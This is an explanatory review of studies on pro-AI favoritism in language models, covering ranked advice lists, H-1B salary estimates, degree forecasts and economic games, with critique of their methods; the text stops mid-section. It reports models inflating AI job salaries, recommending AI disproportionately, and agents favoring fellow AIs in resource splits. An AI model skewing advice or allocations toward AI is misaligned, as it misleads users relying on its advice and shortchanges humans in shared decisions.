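# Pro-AI favoritism in language-model allocation, advice and economic games

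## What would count as a language model favoring AI

A large language model (LLM) shows pro-AI favoritism when it treats AI, or an AI system, better than a comparable alternative and the relevant facts do not justify the difference. LLMs are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. They may favor AI when people ask them what to study, where to work or how to invest. They may also do so when companies use them to build agents, programs that negotiate, divide budgets and deal with other agents with little supervision. Researchers look for this favoritism with tools from labor economics, social psychology and game theory.

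Favoring AI could mean recommending it as a career or investment, or giving AI agents more than humans when dividing resources. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for ranked top-five lists of fields to study, careers, investments and the like, using generic questions such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" AI appeared in about three quarters of the lists, usually in first place. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, had LLM agents split points between two recipients, where more for one meant less for the other. The agents favored their own group when everyone was an AI, but this bias disappeared in a version where their own group consisted of AI agents and the prompt described the other group as human.

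In the top-five lists, AI is a topic: a field, industry, job type or investment that a model can recommend or value. No AI system receives anything. The student who takes the advice gains or loses by it, and one can check the advice against wages, enrollments or returns. In the point-splitting task, AI is a party that receives resources, plays a game or takes on a task, and one can check how the other recipient fared. A model could easily favor AI in one sense without favoring it in the other. For example, it could rank machine learning above every other degree and still give every spare point to the human.

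### Holding the facts equal

Favoritism is any difference in treatment that remains when the relevant facts are the same on both sides. Those facts depend on the task. For a salary estimate, they include the occupation, location and industry. For a split between two anonymous recipients, the recipients' descriptions may be almost the only thing to hold equal.

The simplest test changes only the label, such as a job's title or whether a partner in a game is called "human" or "AI". Any resulting change in the model's answer is a label effect. A label effect is a reason to look for favoritism but doesn't prove it, because the label also carries information. A model can infer something about the work from "AI" in a job title, and something about how a partner will play from the partner being called "AI".

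It also isn't always obvious what neutral treatment would be. Someone who thinks it matters that a person has rent to pay and a software agent doesn't will see an even split as already generous to the AI, while someone who sees the points as tokens in a game will call it fair. Experimenters have to say which facts count before they can interpret the result. Open-ended advice is even harder to judge, because there is no authoritative standard for how often AI should appear. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore call their top-five result "prominence" and keep the word "bias" for tasks where they could compare a model's estimates with recorded outcomes.

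### Other explanations for the same behavior

A language model may recommend AI simply because it is the better option. If AI degrees lead to better pay, for example, an adviser that ranks them first is giving good advice. Ruling this out requires outcome data, not just a reader's opinion that AI is overhyped.

Topic salience is different from favoritism. It is how readily a subject comes up because it is common in the training text or because the question's wording invites it. Many people asked to name an animal will say "dog", even if they prefer cats. Questions about the "most promising" field "at present" may elicit whatever is in the news, and Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that all their recommendation prompts were of this kind. A model can put a salient option at the top of a list without rating it highly on any other measure.

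A model may also hold a mistaken belief about AI that doesn't come from a preference for it. (Here "belief" means a regularity in the model's answers.) Economists drew the relevant distinction while studying racial discrimination in hiring. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, *taste-based* discrimination comes from employers who dislike employing Black workers even though those workers are equally productive. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, *statistical* discrimination comes from employers who cannot observe productivity and infer it from a noisy signal and group identity. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) defines statistical discrimination as occurring when employers draw different inferences about two people with the same signal but different identities, and so pay them different wages.

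An adviser can also favor AI without liking it or disliking the alternatives. Suppose an adviser compares an AI company with a non-AI company, and both companies' records point to 8 percent growth. It gives half the weight to each company's record and half to what it believes is typical of the sector, which is 12 percent for AI and 4 percent for everything else. It therefore forecasts 10 percent growth for the AI company and 6 percent for the other. If both sectors actually average 8 percent, the adviser overestimates the AI company and underestimates the other because its beliefs about the sectors are wrong. Errors like this are fairly common among people. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019) cites research on bail decisions and performance evaluations in which the beliefs behind unequal treatment were biased.

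The mistaken adviser treats AI more favorably than the facts justify, but not because it has a taste for AI. A mistaken belief and a taste call for different remedies. Better information may shrink statistical discrimination, as *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out, but there is no reason to expect it to change a pure taste. One could give the adviser the true sector averages and see whether its forecasts converge.

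When AI is a party, the model's choice can also depend on partner expectation, which is its forecast of how its counterpart will act. A model playing the investor that sends more money to an AI because it forecasts a larger repayment is acting to increase its own returns, and may put no special weight on the AI's earnings.

### What a model's "preference" amounts to

None of these explanations requires a model to have interests of its own. Even the word "preference" requires less than it seems to. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. A model assigns every possible token $i$ a score $u_i$, and the chance of producing that token is

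$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much randomness enters. If only options A and B are in play, A's score is higher by 1 and the temperature is 1, the model picks A about 73 percent of the time; at a temperature of 0.5 it picks A about 88 percent of the time. Economists use the same formula for human choices, with utility where the score stands. A model "prefers" A, in this sense, when A's score is higher.

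Such preferences can be consistent but fragile. Buchanan and Foster found that the models ranked assets consistently, but moving an option to another position in the menu could change the value a model gave it, and adding a plainly inferior third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. They also gave a model a chosen attitude to risk by training it further toward that target (fine-tuning). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that the model has a stable utility function.

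A model could also come to pick AI for ordinary reasons. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several but don't test them: training text that links AI with growth, training that rewards ambitious-sounding answers, model-written text that re-enters the training data, and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) that tell the model it is an AI assistant. Only the last could involve something like self-regard, and even then the word "AI" in the prompt might simply make "AI" more likely in the reply.

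A preference for AI's *interests* is a much stronger claim than a preference for AI as a topic. It says that a gain to an AI counts for more with the model than the same gain to a person. Economists have a convenient way to write this. Let a chooser value an allocation at

$$U = (1-w)\times\text{own payoff} + w\times\text{other's payoff}$$

so that $w$ is the weight on the other party. Favoring AI's interests then means a larger $w$ for an AI than for a human in the same position. A ranked list of degree subjects contains no other party and therefore no $w$, so it cannot be evidence about one. The claim that a model favors AIs *because it is one* goes further still, since $w$ would also have to depend on what the model takes itself to be.

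### The standard games

Researchers usually measure $w$ and expectations with economic games, though choices in most of these games reflect both. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) publish the exact wording of several games and the choices of 78,657 people, most of them university students.

The dictator game is the closest thing to a direct measure of $w$. One player divides a sum, say 100 dollars, and the other must accept the split. Someone who cared only about their own money would give nothing, but people in the data of Jackson and colleagues gave 25.7 dollars on average. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes the game as a pure measure of prosociality because the recipient cannot retaliate or repay.

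Some versions offer only two allocations. In one that Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) gave models in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, either the chooser gets 600 and the other player 400, or the chooser gets 300 and the other player 700. By the formula above, the first is worth $600-200w$ and the second $300+400w$, so the chooser prefers the second when $w$ is above 0.5. By this measure, a model that took the 600 when facing a human and the 300 when facing an AI would be putting more weight on the AI's payoff. But the difference could also come from social norms. People surveyed by Niszczota and Antoniou rated splits as less appropriate when an LLM made them on someone's behalf than when a human did. That finding concerns AI as the giver, not the recipient, but it shows that norms can depend on whether a party is labeled human or AI, and a model trained on human text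 might reproduce such norms.

The trust game adds repayment. An investor with 100 dollars sends some of it to a banker, the amount triples, and the banker decides how much to return. If the investor sends 50 dollars and the banker returns 75 of the resulting 150, the investor ends with 125 and the banker with 75. Sending money is profitable only if the banker returns more than a third of the tripled amount. Human bankers holding 150 dollars returned 59.4 on average, or about 40 percent, which is only slightly more than a third. An investor who expects a 30 percent return expects to get back 90 cents for each dollar sent, and one who expects 40 percent expects 1.20 dollars. A selfish, risk-neutral investor would send nothing in the first case and everything in the second. A modest difference in how much an investor expects AI and human bankers to return could therefore look like extreme favoritism.

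In Jackson and colleagues' version of the public goods game, four players each hold 20 dollars and choose how much to contribute to a shared project, which pays every player half of the total contributed. Each dollar contributed therefore returns only 50 cents to the contributor but two dollars to the group as a whole. If all four players contribute everything, each receives 40 dollars. If one keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 50 dollars and the others with 30. People contributed 8.9 dollars on average. A player who contributes more in a group of AIs may care more about them, or may just expect them to contribute their share.

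In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Gao and Raffo's *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, but two players who defect for ten rounds earn 10 points each, and two who cooperate earn 30 each. The partner's likely reaction therefore matters a great deal over repeated rounds. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round.

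Generosity plays almost no part in the last game. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess 33, one who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and further steps of this reasoning bring the guess closer to 0. The average human guess was 32.2. If a model guesses lower against "AI" opponents than against "human" ones, it probably expects AIs to reason through more steps, which is almost purely a partner expectation.

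### Playing by prompt, for imaginary money

A model plays by receiving the rules as text and replying with a choice. Jackson and colleagues asked for an amount in square brackets, which a short program extracted. Where the program failed, two other models read the reply, and a person settled any disagreement. Gao and Raffo called the moves "blue" and "yellow" so that the models would not recognize the prisoner's dilemma. To give a model the history of earlier rounds, they pasted the record into the prompt. A model retains nothing between runs unless the experimenter supplies it, so an experimenter can easily run the same model through the "human" and "AI" versions of a game without one affecting the other, which nobody can do with a human subject.

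The prompt also affects how a model plays. Horton and colleagues told models "You only care about fairness between players", or that they cared only about the total payoff, or only about their own. The models mostly played accordingly. Without such instructions, one model tended to play selfishly and others chose whatever maximized the total. A result therefore applies to a model under a particular prompt. Asking the model to explain its choices does not reliably solve this problem. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) cites research showing that models' written reasoning often fails to match their final decisions.

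Language models also receive no real payment. The original human experiment converted points into money, but Gao and Raffo dropped this step, reasoning that LLMs need no incentive. Verbal offers of money seem to have little effect on effort, since *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports no detectable effect on performance across 23 models. The amounts stated in a prompt can still affect choices. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), removing the payment scheme barely changed how consistent a GPT model's choices were, but multiplying the stakes by 1,000 lowered a Qwen model's consistency score on risky choices to 0.802, where 1 is perfect consistency.

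A model that gives away half of an imaginary 100 dollars gives up nothing, so we learn little about what it would sacrifice, if it can sacrifice anything. Comparing its gifts to "AI" and "human" recipients is more informative, because the money is equally imaginary in both cases. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) observes that far fewer studies give LLM agents choices with real economic effects on human participants.

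## How often models recommend AI when asked for advice

The main evidence that language models favor AI as a topic comes from top-five lists that Trabelsi and colleagues collected. They asked five questions each about investment, study, careers and startups. The career questions, for example, were about industries, job roles, career paths, professions and types of jobs. They worded each question in five ways, such as "What are the five best career paths currently?" and "List five most promising career paths at present." This gave them 100 prompts, none of which includes any information about the person asking.

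The researchers used a dictionary of AI-related terms to decide which items in the lists counted as AI. They then calculated *inclusion*, the share of lists with at least one AI item, and *conditional rank*, the average position of the highest AI item in those lists. For example, the list "nursing, machine learning, law, AI ethics, accounting" counts once toward inclusion and contributes a rank of 2 to the average.

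Both measures omit information. Inclusion is the same for a list with one AI item as for a list with five. Conditional rank excludes lists without AI, so a model that mentioned AI in only one of 100 lists, but put it first there, would get a perfect score of 1.

### Results for eleven models

The revised version of October 2026 covers eleven models. Four are closed, meaning that their developers keep the trained parameters private, and seven are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The researchers switched off or minimized reasoning, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. AI appeared in 75.18 percent of the lists, with a mean conditional rank of 1.23. With one list per model and prompt, the percentages correspond to these counts:

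| Domain | Lists | Lists with AI | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and startups | 550 | 544 | 98.9% |
| Careers | 275 | 169 | 61.45% |
| Investment | 275 | 114 | 41.45% |
| All | 1,100 | 827 | 75.18% |

AI's mean rank of 1.23 in the lists that included it implies that it came first in at least 77 percent of them. Ranking AI second or lower puts it at least one full place from the top, so at most 23 percent of those lists could have done so. AI therefore came first in well over half of all 1,100 lists.

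The overall inclusion rate depends heavily on which domains the researchers chose. About two thirds of the lists that included AI came from the study and startup domains. In the careers and investment domains combined, AI appeared in only slightly more than half of the lists (283 of 550).

The choice of questions within a domain also affects how often models recommend AI. Two of the five investment questions asked for asset classes and portfolio strategies, where the natural answers are things like bonds, real estate and index funds rather than AI. If every list of sectors and themes had included AI and no other investment list had, inclusion would have been 40 percent, close to the observed 41.45 percent. A low investment rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are cautious about AI investments. The startup questions make AI answers more likely, because they ask for ideas for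 software, products and software subscriptions. Almost any software idea can include AI, even if AI is a small part of it, as in an "AI-powered" bookkeeping app.

A model can also include AI in nearly every answer without strongly preferring it. An item only has to make the top five, so a model that consistently ranks AI fourth among fields to study will include it every time. Conditional rank is meant to show how strong the preference is, but it has problems of its own.

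*Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025), a smaller experiment, examined 60 responses about the skills needed for entry-level computing jobs in ten African countries. Here too, every model recommended AI, naming skills in AI, machine learning or language processing, while only a third of the models named cybersecurity or data analytics. But the number of AI mentions ranged from 37 for one model to 271 for another, a difference that a yes-or-no measure would miss. The result is also much less surprising than AI's place in a list of degrees, since AI is a part of computing.

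### The January version and the gap between closed and open models

The first version, from January 2026, covered seventeen models. Four were closed models, namely GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The other thirteen were open-weight and included two GPT-OSS models, three Qwen3 models, two DeepSeek models, two Mixtral models, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Yi-1.5 and Dolphin (a modified Yi-1.5).

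In that version, the closed models included AI in 88.3 percent of their lists and the open-weight models in 75.2 percent. Trabelsi and colleagues suggested that the later stages of training might explain this gap, if users rate answers that mention AI as more helpful and developers train closed models on those ratings. They also mentioned differences in training data and deployment policies, but said they could not tell these explanations apart without the companies' training records.

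The January text also contains a claim of "1.7 times", but the ratio of these overall rates is 1.17 (88.3 divided by 75.2). No closed model could include AI 1.7 times as often as the open-weight average of 75.2 percent, because it would need AI in 128 percent of its lists. A ratio of 1.7 is possible only where open-weight models include AI much less often. In investment, where the closed models included AI in 70 percent of their lists, the open-weight models would have had to include it in about 41 percent.

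In the revised version, the gap falls from 13 percentage points to 4, with closed models averaging 77.75 percent and open-weight models 73.7 percent. It's hard to say why, because the panel of models changed between the versions. The January panel included open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, such as the two Mixtrals, alongside closed models from 2025. Some of the original gap may therefore have been due to the models' ages, since newer models learn from text in which AI is a bigger subject. A gap that shrinks this much between two versions of the same experiment is weak evidence that closed models are especially inclined to recommend AI.

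The January version also took the closed models' consistency as a sign of a rigid default in favor of AI rather than a real assessment of the options. But the researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero, at which a model always produces its highest-scoring token, and this makes answers more consistent. A model that slightly favors AI can then give the same list as one that strongly favors it. Repeating the prompts at a higher temperature and counting how often AI drops out of the list would better distinguish the two.

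### No reference list

Trabelsi and colleagues use the word "prominence" because they have no correct rate to compare with 75 percent, so they can't say it is too high.

Rankings of fast-growing jobs differ on whether AI careers come first. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations*, which covers projected employment growth from 2025 to 2035, nurse practitioners rank first at 41.0 percent, followed by solar panel installers, data scientists, wind turbine technicians, and medical and health services managers. None of these titles mentions AI. However, NewsNation reported that "AI engineer" came first in the 2026 edition of LinkedIn's list of fastest-growing roles, with AI consultants and strategists near the top.

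An adviser who answered every career question with the official top five would have an inclusion rate of zero, while one who used LinkedIn's top five would have a rate of 100 percent and a conditional rank of 1. The models' rate of 61.45 percent is therefore too high compared with the official list and too low compared with LinkedIn's.

Both lists are valid, but they measure different things. The Bureau makes ten-year projections for a fixed set of occupations, while LinkedIn counted jobs that its members started between January 2023 and July 2025. LinkedIn's list fits a question about the top job roles "right now" somewhat better, though a student who will work for forty years may care more about the Bureau's. A fast-growing job also isn't necessarily a good one. Solar panel installers rank second on the Bureau's list, but their median wage of $53,140 is only slightly above the $50,980 for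 all occupations.

Comparing the models with chance would not easily avoid this problem, because the chance rate depends on how finely one divides the fields. If a model picked five fields at random from 20 comparable ones, AI would appear in 25 percent of its lists. If there were only 10 fields, AI would appear in 50 percent. AI could count as its own field or as part of computer science. Similarly, AI, cloud computing and semiconductors could count as separate sectors or as a single "technology" sector.

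The January version appealed to expert opinion instead. In the investment lists that included AI, the closed models ranked it 1.54 on average, and Trabelsi and colleagues contrasted this with the International Monetary Fund's more careful view and with warnings of a bubble. I don't think that contrast works, because an investor who considers AI stocks overpriced can still name AI as one of the five leading investment themes.

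A better comparison would be to give the same 100 prompts to career counselors and financial advisers and code their lists with the same dictionary. This would show whether models recommend AI more often than people in the same role. It wouldn't show that the people are right, since they may be too enthusiastic about AI themselves. Checking that requires questions with recorded answers, and Trabelsi and colleagues used salaries and numbers of degrees.

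### What first place means

The January version compared AI's mean rank with 3, the middle of a five-item list. AI's average position would be 3 if a model listed five items in random order and exactly one of them was AI. By this standard, a mean rank of 1.23 looks like a very strong preference.

The comparison already goes wrong when a list has more than one AI item, because the measure uses only the highest. If $k$ of the five items are AI and the order is random, the expected position of the highest one is

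$$\frac{6}{k+1}$$

which gives 3 for one AI item, 2 for two, 1.5 for three and 1.2 for four. A model that wrote four AI items and one other, in no particular order, would therefore score about what the eleven models scored on average. This could well happen with startup ideas, where a model may attach AI to most of its suggestions. It is a less likely explanation for fields of study, where AI has to compete with medicine, engineering and so on. The number of AI items in each list would show how much of the low rank this accounts for.

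A more basic problem remains even if every list has only one AI item. Models write lists from top to bottom rather than in random order, and they may write the most salient item first. If so, the right baseline rank for that item is close to 1, and we would expect a mean rank of 1.23 with or without a preference for AI.

An experiment on brands shows that the option a model lists first isn't always the one it prefers. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, such as running shoes or airlines. In separate conversations, he asked the same models to recommend a brand, then asked, "Which one would you pick?" The brand a model named by default was usually among its recommendations. When it was, the model listed it first 60 percent of the time but picked it only 37 percent of the time. Picking at random from the lists would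 have produced it 30 percent of the time.

The follow-up question shows that the models prefer default brands only slightly more often than chance. A researcher who had only the lists would conclude that the preference is strong, because default brands come first in them about twice as often as they would in a random order.

The Nike result may not apply to AI as a field. Parikh did not tell models to rank the brands they recommended, whereas Trabelsi and colleagues asked for a "top 5", so first place should mean more in their lists. Still, none of their 100 prompts asks a model to choose one item from its list, as Parikh's follow-up question does. Adding that question would take little work. If models put AI first and then picked it about a fifth of the time, its rank would reflect little more than how readily it comes up. That explanation would be much less satisfying if they picked it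 80 percent of the time.

### What counts as an AI answer

Inclusion and rank both depend on which terms are in the dictionary. Matching words to a fixed dictionary takes little effort, is repeatable, and applies the same rule to every model. But it can miss recommendations that rely on AI's growth without naming AI. A list that recommends semiconductors, data centers and robotics may be more optimistic about AI than one that mentions AI only once, yet it could count as not recommending AI.

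A word match can also overcount recommendations of AI. It would count "Technology (cloud, cybersecurity, AI)", which recommends technology in general. It would also count "AI ethics" and "AI regulation", which a student might study because they distrust AI. Product ideas are the hardest to code because the AI in them may be anything from the whole product to a marketing label. A stricter coding could count only items whose main subject is AI, and people could check a sample of the decisions.

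Even a careful coder would have to make some arbitrary decisions about what counts as AI. In its salary experiment, the January version classified "Machine Learning Engineer" as an AI job but not "Senior Data Scientist." Data scientists are third in the Bureau of Labor Statistics list, so an adviser who always repeats the official top five would have an inclusion rate of 100 percent if they count as AI and zero if they don't.

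## Whether models overestimate AI jobs and degree programs

Trabelsi and colleagues gave eleven models salary and degree tasks that let them measure how far off each answer is. If a model estimates $165,000 for a job that pays $150,000, it is 10 percent too high.

The relevant measure of bias toward AI is benchmarked bias, the gap between a model's error on AI cases and its error on comparable non-AI cases. A high salary estimate for AI jobs doesn't show bias by itself, because those jobs may pay more and the model may overestimate everyone's salary. Benchmarked bias depends on the quality of the comparison cases and the recorded answers. If a recorded answer belongs to a different question from the one the model received, the difference between that answer and the model's estimate may not be an error.

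### The salary experiment

The wages come from US visa paperwork. An employer who wants to hire a foreign professional on an H-1B visa must first file an application that gives the job's title, occupation code, location, industry and wage, and the Department of Labor publishes these records. Trabelsi and colleagues used certified applications for full-time jobs from fiscal years 2023 to 2025. For each record they calculated the signed percentage error

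$$e = \frac{\hat{w}-w}{w}\times 100$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the model's estimate and $w$ is the recorded wage. Overestimates are positive and underestimates negative, so random errors tend to cancel out in the average.

One of the eleven models, Qwen3.6-27B, sorted the job titles by scoring each from 0 to 100 on how clearly it indicated AI work. Titles scoring 70 or more counted as AI, those scoring 30 or less counted as non-AI, and the researchers dropped the rest. A human expert who saw only the titles agreed with the model on 190 of 200.

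The researchers then grouped the records into blocks with the same fiscal year, occupation code, state, industry code and wage level, which is the Department's four-step scale from "entry level" to "fully competent". From each block they drew equal numbers of AI and non-AI records at random, so a block with five AI jobs and two others contributed two of each. This left 2,004 records in 655 blocks, 495 of which contained a single pair.

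Each prompt gave the job title, occupation, city and state, industry code and number of positions, and asked for the yearly salary as a whole number. It left out the employer and the wage level.

On average, the models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 11.03 percent and for the matched jobs by 3.51 percent. The gap, adjusted for the blocks, is 7.52 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.24 to 8.81. For a job with a recorded wage of $150,000, the gap amounts to about $11,300. All eleven models showed a gap in the same direction, from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average gap changes little under other analyses, rising to 8.51 points when every block is weighted equally and to 7.71 when the model that classified the titles is left out.

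### The gaps in the January version

The January version of the experiment used 2,000 job titles in 385 blocks. Among the closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap at 13.01 points, followed by GPT-5.1 at 11.26, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 9.41 and Grok 4.1 Fast at 4.87. Nine of the ten open-weight models also had a statistically significant gap, and only Mixtral-8x7B did not. Trabelsi and colleagues reported averages of 10.29 points for closed models and 4.24 for open-weight ones, and concluded that closed models inflate AI salaries about 2.4 times as much. (The four closed-model figures actually average 9.64, so there is a small unexplained discrepancy.)

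This difference is gone in the revised version. The four closed models now average 7.0 points and the seven open-weight models 7.8. Without DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is far above the others, the open-weight average is 6.0, only one point below the closed average.

The revised experiment used both newer models and better matching. The January blocks did not account for wage level. If the AI jobs in that sample were more often entry-level than the jobs they were compared with, their recorded wages would have been lower for that reason alone, and the models' estimates would have looked too high. The published averages don't show how much of the change is due to the models and how much to the matching.

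### Swapping the job titles

The gap could come from something other than the job title. The blocks match jobs on state but not on city, so the AI jobs might, for example, be in San Francisco and the others in Sacramento, and models might overestimate all salaries in San Francisco.

To check this, Trabelsi and colleagues took the 495 blocks with a single pair and swapped the titles. For example, if a pair consisted of a "Machine Learning Engineer" in one city and a "Java Developer" in another, each model estimated the salary for each job under both titles, with the location, industry and everything else in the prompt unchanged. On average, the AI title raised the estimate for the same job by 10.17 percent.

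Some of that increase is justified, because the AI jobs in these pairs had recorded wages 2.66 percent higher than their partners. Both figures are ratios, so the right way to compare them is to divide:

$$\frac{1.1017}{1.0266}\approx 1.073$$

The models therefore raised their estimates 7.32 percent more than the recorded premium would justify, according to Trabelsi and colleagues. For example, a model that estimates $150,000 for the job under its non-AI title would estimate about $165,300 under the AI title, while the recorded premium would justify only about $154,000.

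The swap rules out location and industry as explanations. Its results are also similar for open-weight models (10.54 percent) and closed ones (9.54 percent), which is another reason to doubt the January gap between them.

### What else changes with the title

It's harder to say what about the title raises the estimate. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that editing a fact in a prompt always changes the wording too, and models react to wording. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time, so the first figure is not by itself good evidence of gender bias.

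Yang and colleagues compare each targeted edit with harmless paraphrases that change about the same share of the text, because larger rewordings change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent when it altered 60 percent. When they repeated an earlier experiment on medical advice with this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five concerned an exaggerated, emotional writing style, not gender.

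The salary experiment has no such baseline either, but the same objection is weaker here. The share of changed answers rises whenever a model is unstable, even if its answers move in no consistent direction. Trabelsi and colleagues instead measured the average change with its sign. If new wording only made the estimates vary randomly, the increases and decreases would mostly cancel out over 495 pairs and eleven models, rather than produce a consistent increase of 10 percent.

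Yang and colleagues also found such an effect when they asked models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. For Qwen3-32B, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the model's score for "professor" relative to "nurse". A signed measure can therefore detect a bias that a count of changed answers would make look negligible.

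The more serious problem is that changing the title also changes the job. Replacing "Programmer Analyst" with "Machine Learning Engineer" adds AI, but it also turns an analyst into an engineer and a general role into a specialized one. "AI Research Scientist" suggests a doctorate. A model could respond to any of these differences and still appear to show the expected effect of an AI label. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that the swap tests the complete title and doesn't isolate the word "AI".

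Paraphrasing doesn't help much here, since few rewordings of a three-word job title describe the same job. A better control would be to include equally specialized non-AI titles, such as "Cloud Security Engineer", in the same blocks. If models raised their estimates for those titles by 7 percent more than the records justify, the finding would be about specialized technical work rather than AI. It would also help to make a smaller edit, such as changing "Software Engineer, AI" to "Software Engineer, Payments", which keeps the seniority and type of work the same.

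### What the recorded wage measures

All of these results depend on the recorded wage being what the job pays, but according to the appendix of the revised version, the outcome is the *prevailing wage*, which is a different measure.

The Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages* defines the prevailing wage as the average pay of similarly employed workers in the same occupation and area. An H-1B employer must pay at least this wage or what it pays its own comparable staff, whichever is higher. In a news release, the Department of Labor (2026) describes the prevailing wage as effectively a floor.

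The Congressional Research Service's *Prevailing Wage Requirements for H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3 Workers in Specialty Occupations* explains how the Department calculates it. A government survey provides the distribution of pay for each occupation in each area, but not for each skill level. The Department uses the average for the lowest-paid third of workers as Level I and the average for the other two thirds as Level IV. It then spaces Levels II and III evenly between them. For software developers in San Francisco, the National Foundation for American Policy's *An Analysis of DOL's Proposed Rule on Prevailing Wage* (2026) gives the following figures:

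| Level | Prevailing wage |
|---|---|
| I | $135,699 |
| II | $161,637 |
| III | $187,574 |
| IV | $213,512 |

The job title does not affect this calculation once someone has chosen the occupation code and level. Suppose a San Francisco company hires a machine learning engineer for $200,000 and a web developer for $170,000, and files both jobs as software developers at Level II. The prevailing wage for each is $161,637. A model that estimated both salaries exactly would be counted as overestimating the machine learning engineer's pay by 23.7 percent and the web developer's by 5.2 percent, a pro-AI gap of 18.5 percentage points.

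The matching makes this problem worse. Records in the same block share the year, occupation, state and level, which determine nearly all of the prevailing wage, so the remaining differences are mostly between cities. The job title could still matter somewhat, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is the first LCA requirement, regarding wages?* lets employers rely on private wage surveys and other legitimate sources, and a private survey might have its own entry for AI engineers. But the recorded premium of 2.66 percent probably reflects where AI jobs are more than how much more they pay.

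The prompt doesn't solve the problem, because its wording is "the yearly salary", with no mention of the prevailing wage. The system message describes the task as estimating salaries for H-1B applications, so a model might answer with the legal minimum, but the more natural reading is that the user wants to know what the job pays.

#### How much the benchmark could matter

Employers usually offer more than the minimum. The National Foundation for American Policy, which opposes a plan to raise prevailing wages, puts the average difference at 10.6 to 12.7 percent, citing an exhibit to the plan, the Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026). Another Department figure gives a similar result. The plan would raise the Level I wage by 33.4 percent on average, and Bloomberg Government's *H-1B Employers Would Pay Higher Wages in New Trump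 Proposal* puts the new level 18 percent above the average offered wage. Offered wages at Level I are therefore about 13 percent above the current minimum (1.334 / 1.18 = 1.13).

A model that estimated every offered wage perfectly would appear to overestimate by roughly 11 to 13 percent. The models' average overestimate was 11.03 percent for AI jobs, which is about right by that standard, and 3.51 percent for other jobs, which is too low. The 11 to 13 percent range is based on H-1B jobs in general rather than the 2,004 in the experiment, so this comparison isn't enough to conclude that models undervalue ordinary jobs. But "overestimates AI jobs" may be the wrong description even if the gap between the two groups is real.

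The gap disappears only if AI jobs pay further above the prevailing wage than comparable jobs do. If the non-AI jobs paid 10 percent above the prevailing wage, the AI jobs would have to pay about 18 percent above it, because $1.10\times 1.1103/1.0351\approx 1.18$. A premium of around 7 percent for AI jobs within the same occupation and level would therefore account for the entire result. That doesn't seem far-fetched when companies compete for AI engineers, but none of the averages above separates AI jobs from others.

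The Department's files also contain the wage each employer offered, and Trabelsi and colleagues kept only records where this was a single positive number rather than a range. Anyone with the data could therefore recalculate every error against the offered wage without rerunning any model.

The choice of records also raises a doubt about the objection. The researchers had little reason to require a single offered wage if they used only the prevailing wage, so the appendix may have described the outcome incorrectly. If they did compare the estimates with offered pay, most of the objection no longer applies and the 7.52 points are much better evidence of bias. Offered wages would still leave out bonuses that the employer doesn't guarantee, which a model may include when it estimates an AI engineer's pay.

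### Forecasting the size of degree programs

The degree-program experiment avoids this problem because the models had to forecast the same number that colleges reported. Trabelsi and colleagues used federal data on how many degrees and other awards each US institution conferred in each program from 2022 to 2024. They compared programs officially classified as "Artificial Intelligence" with programs in 15 neighboring computing subjects, such as computer science, information technology and cybersecurity.

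The cases are *program-years*, meaning one program at one institution and award level in one year. The 608 cases, half AI and half not, are grouped into 286 blocks. Programs in the same block share the year, award level, region, and type and size of institution. They also had a similar number of graduates in the previous year, or all lacked a record of it. The prompt included the previous year's graduate count but not the institution's name.

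An ordinary percentage error doesn't work here, because 209 of the 608 program-years had no graduates and one can't divide by zero. The researchers therefore added one to both numbers and took the logarithm of the ratio:

$$e=\log\left(\frac{1+\hat{y}}{1+y}\right)$$

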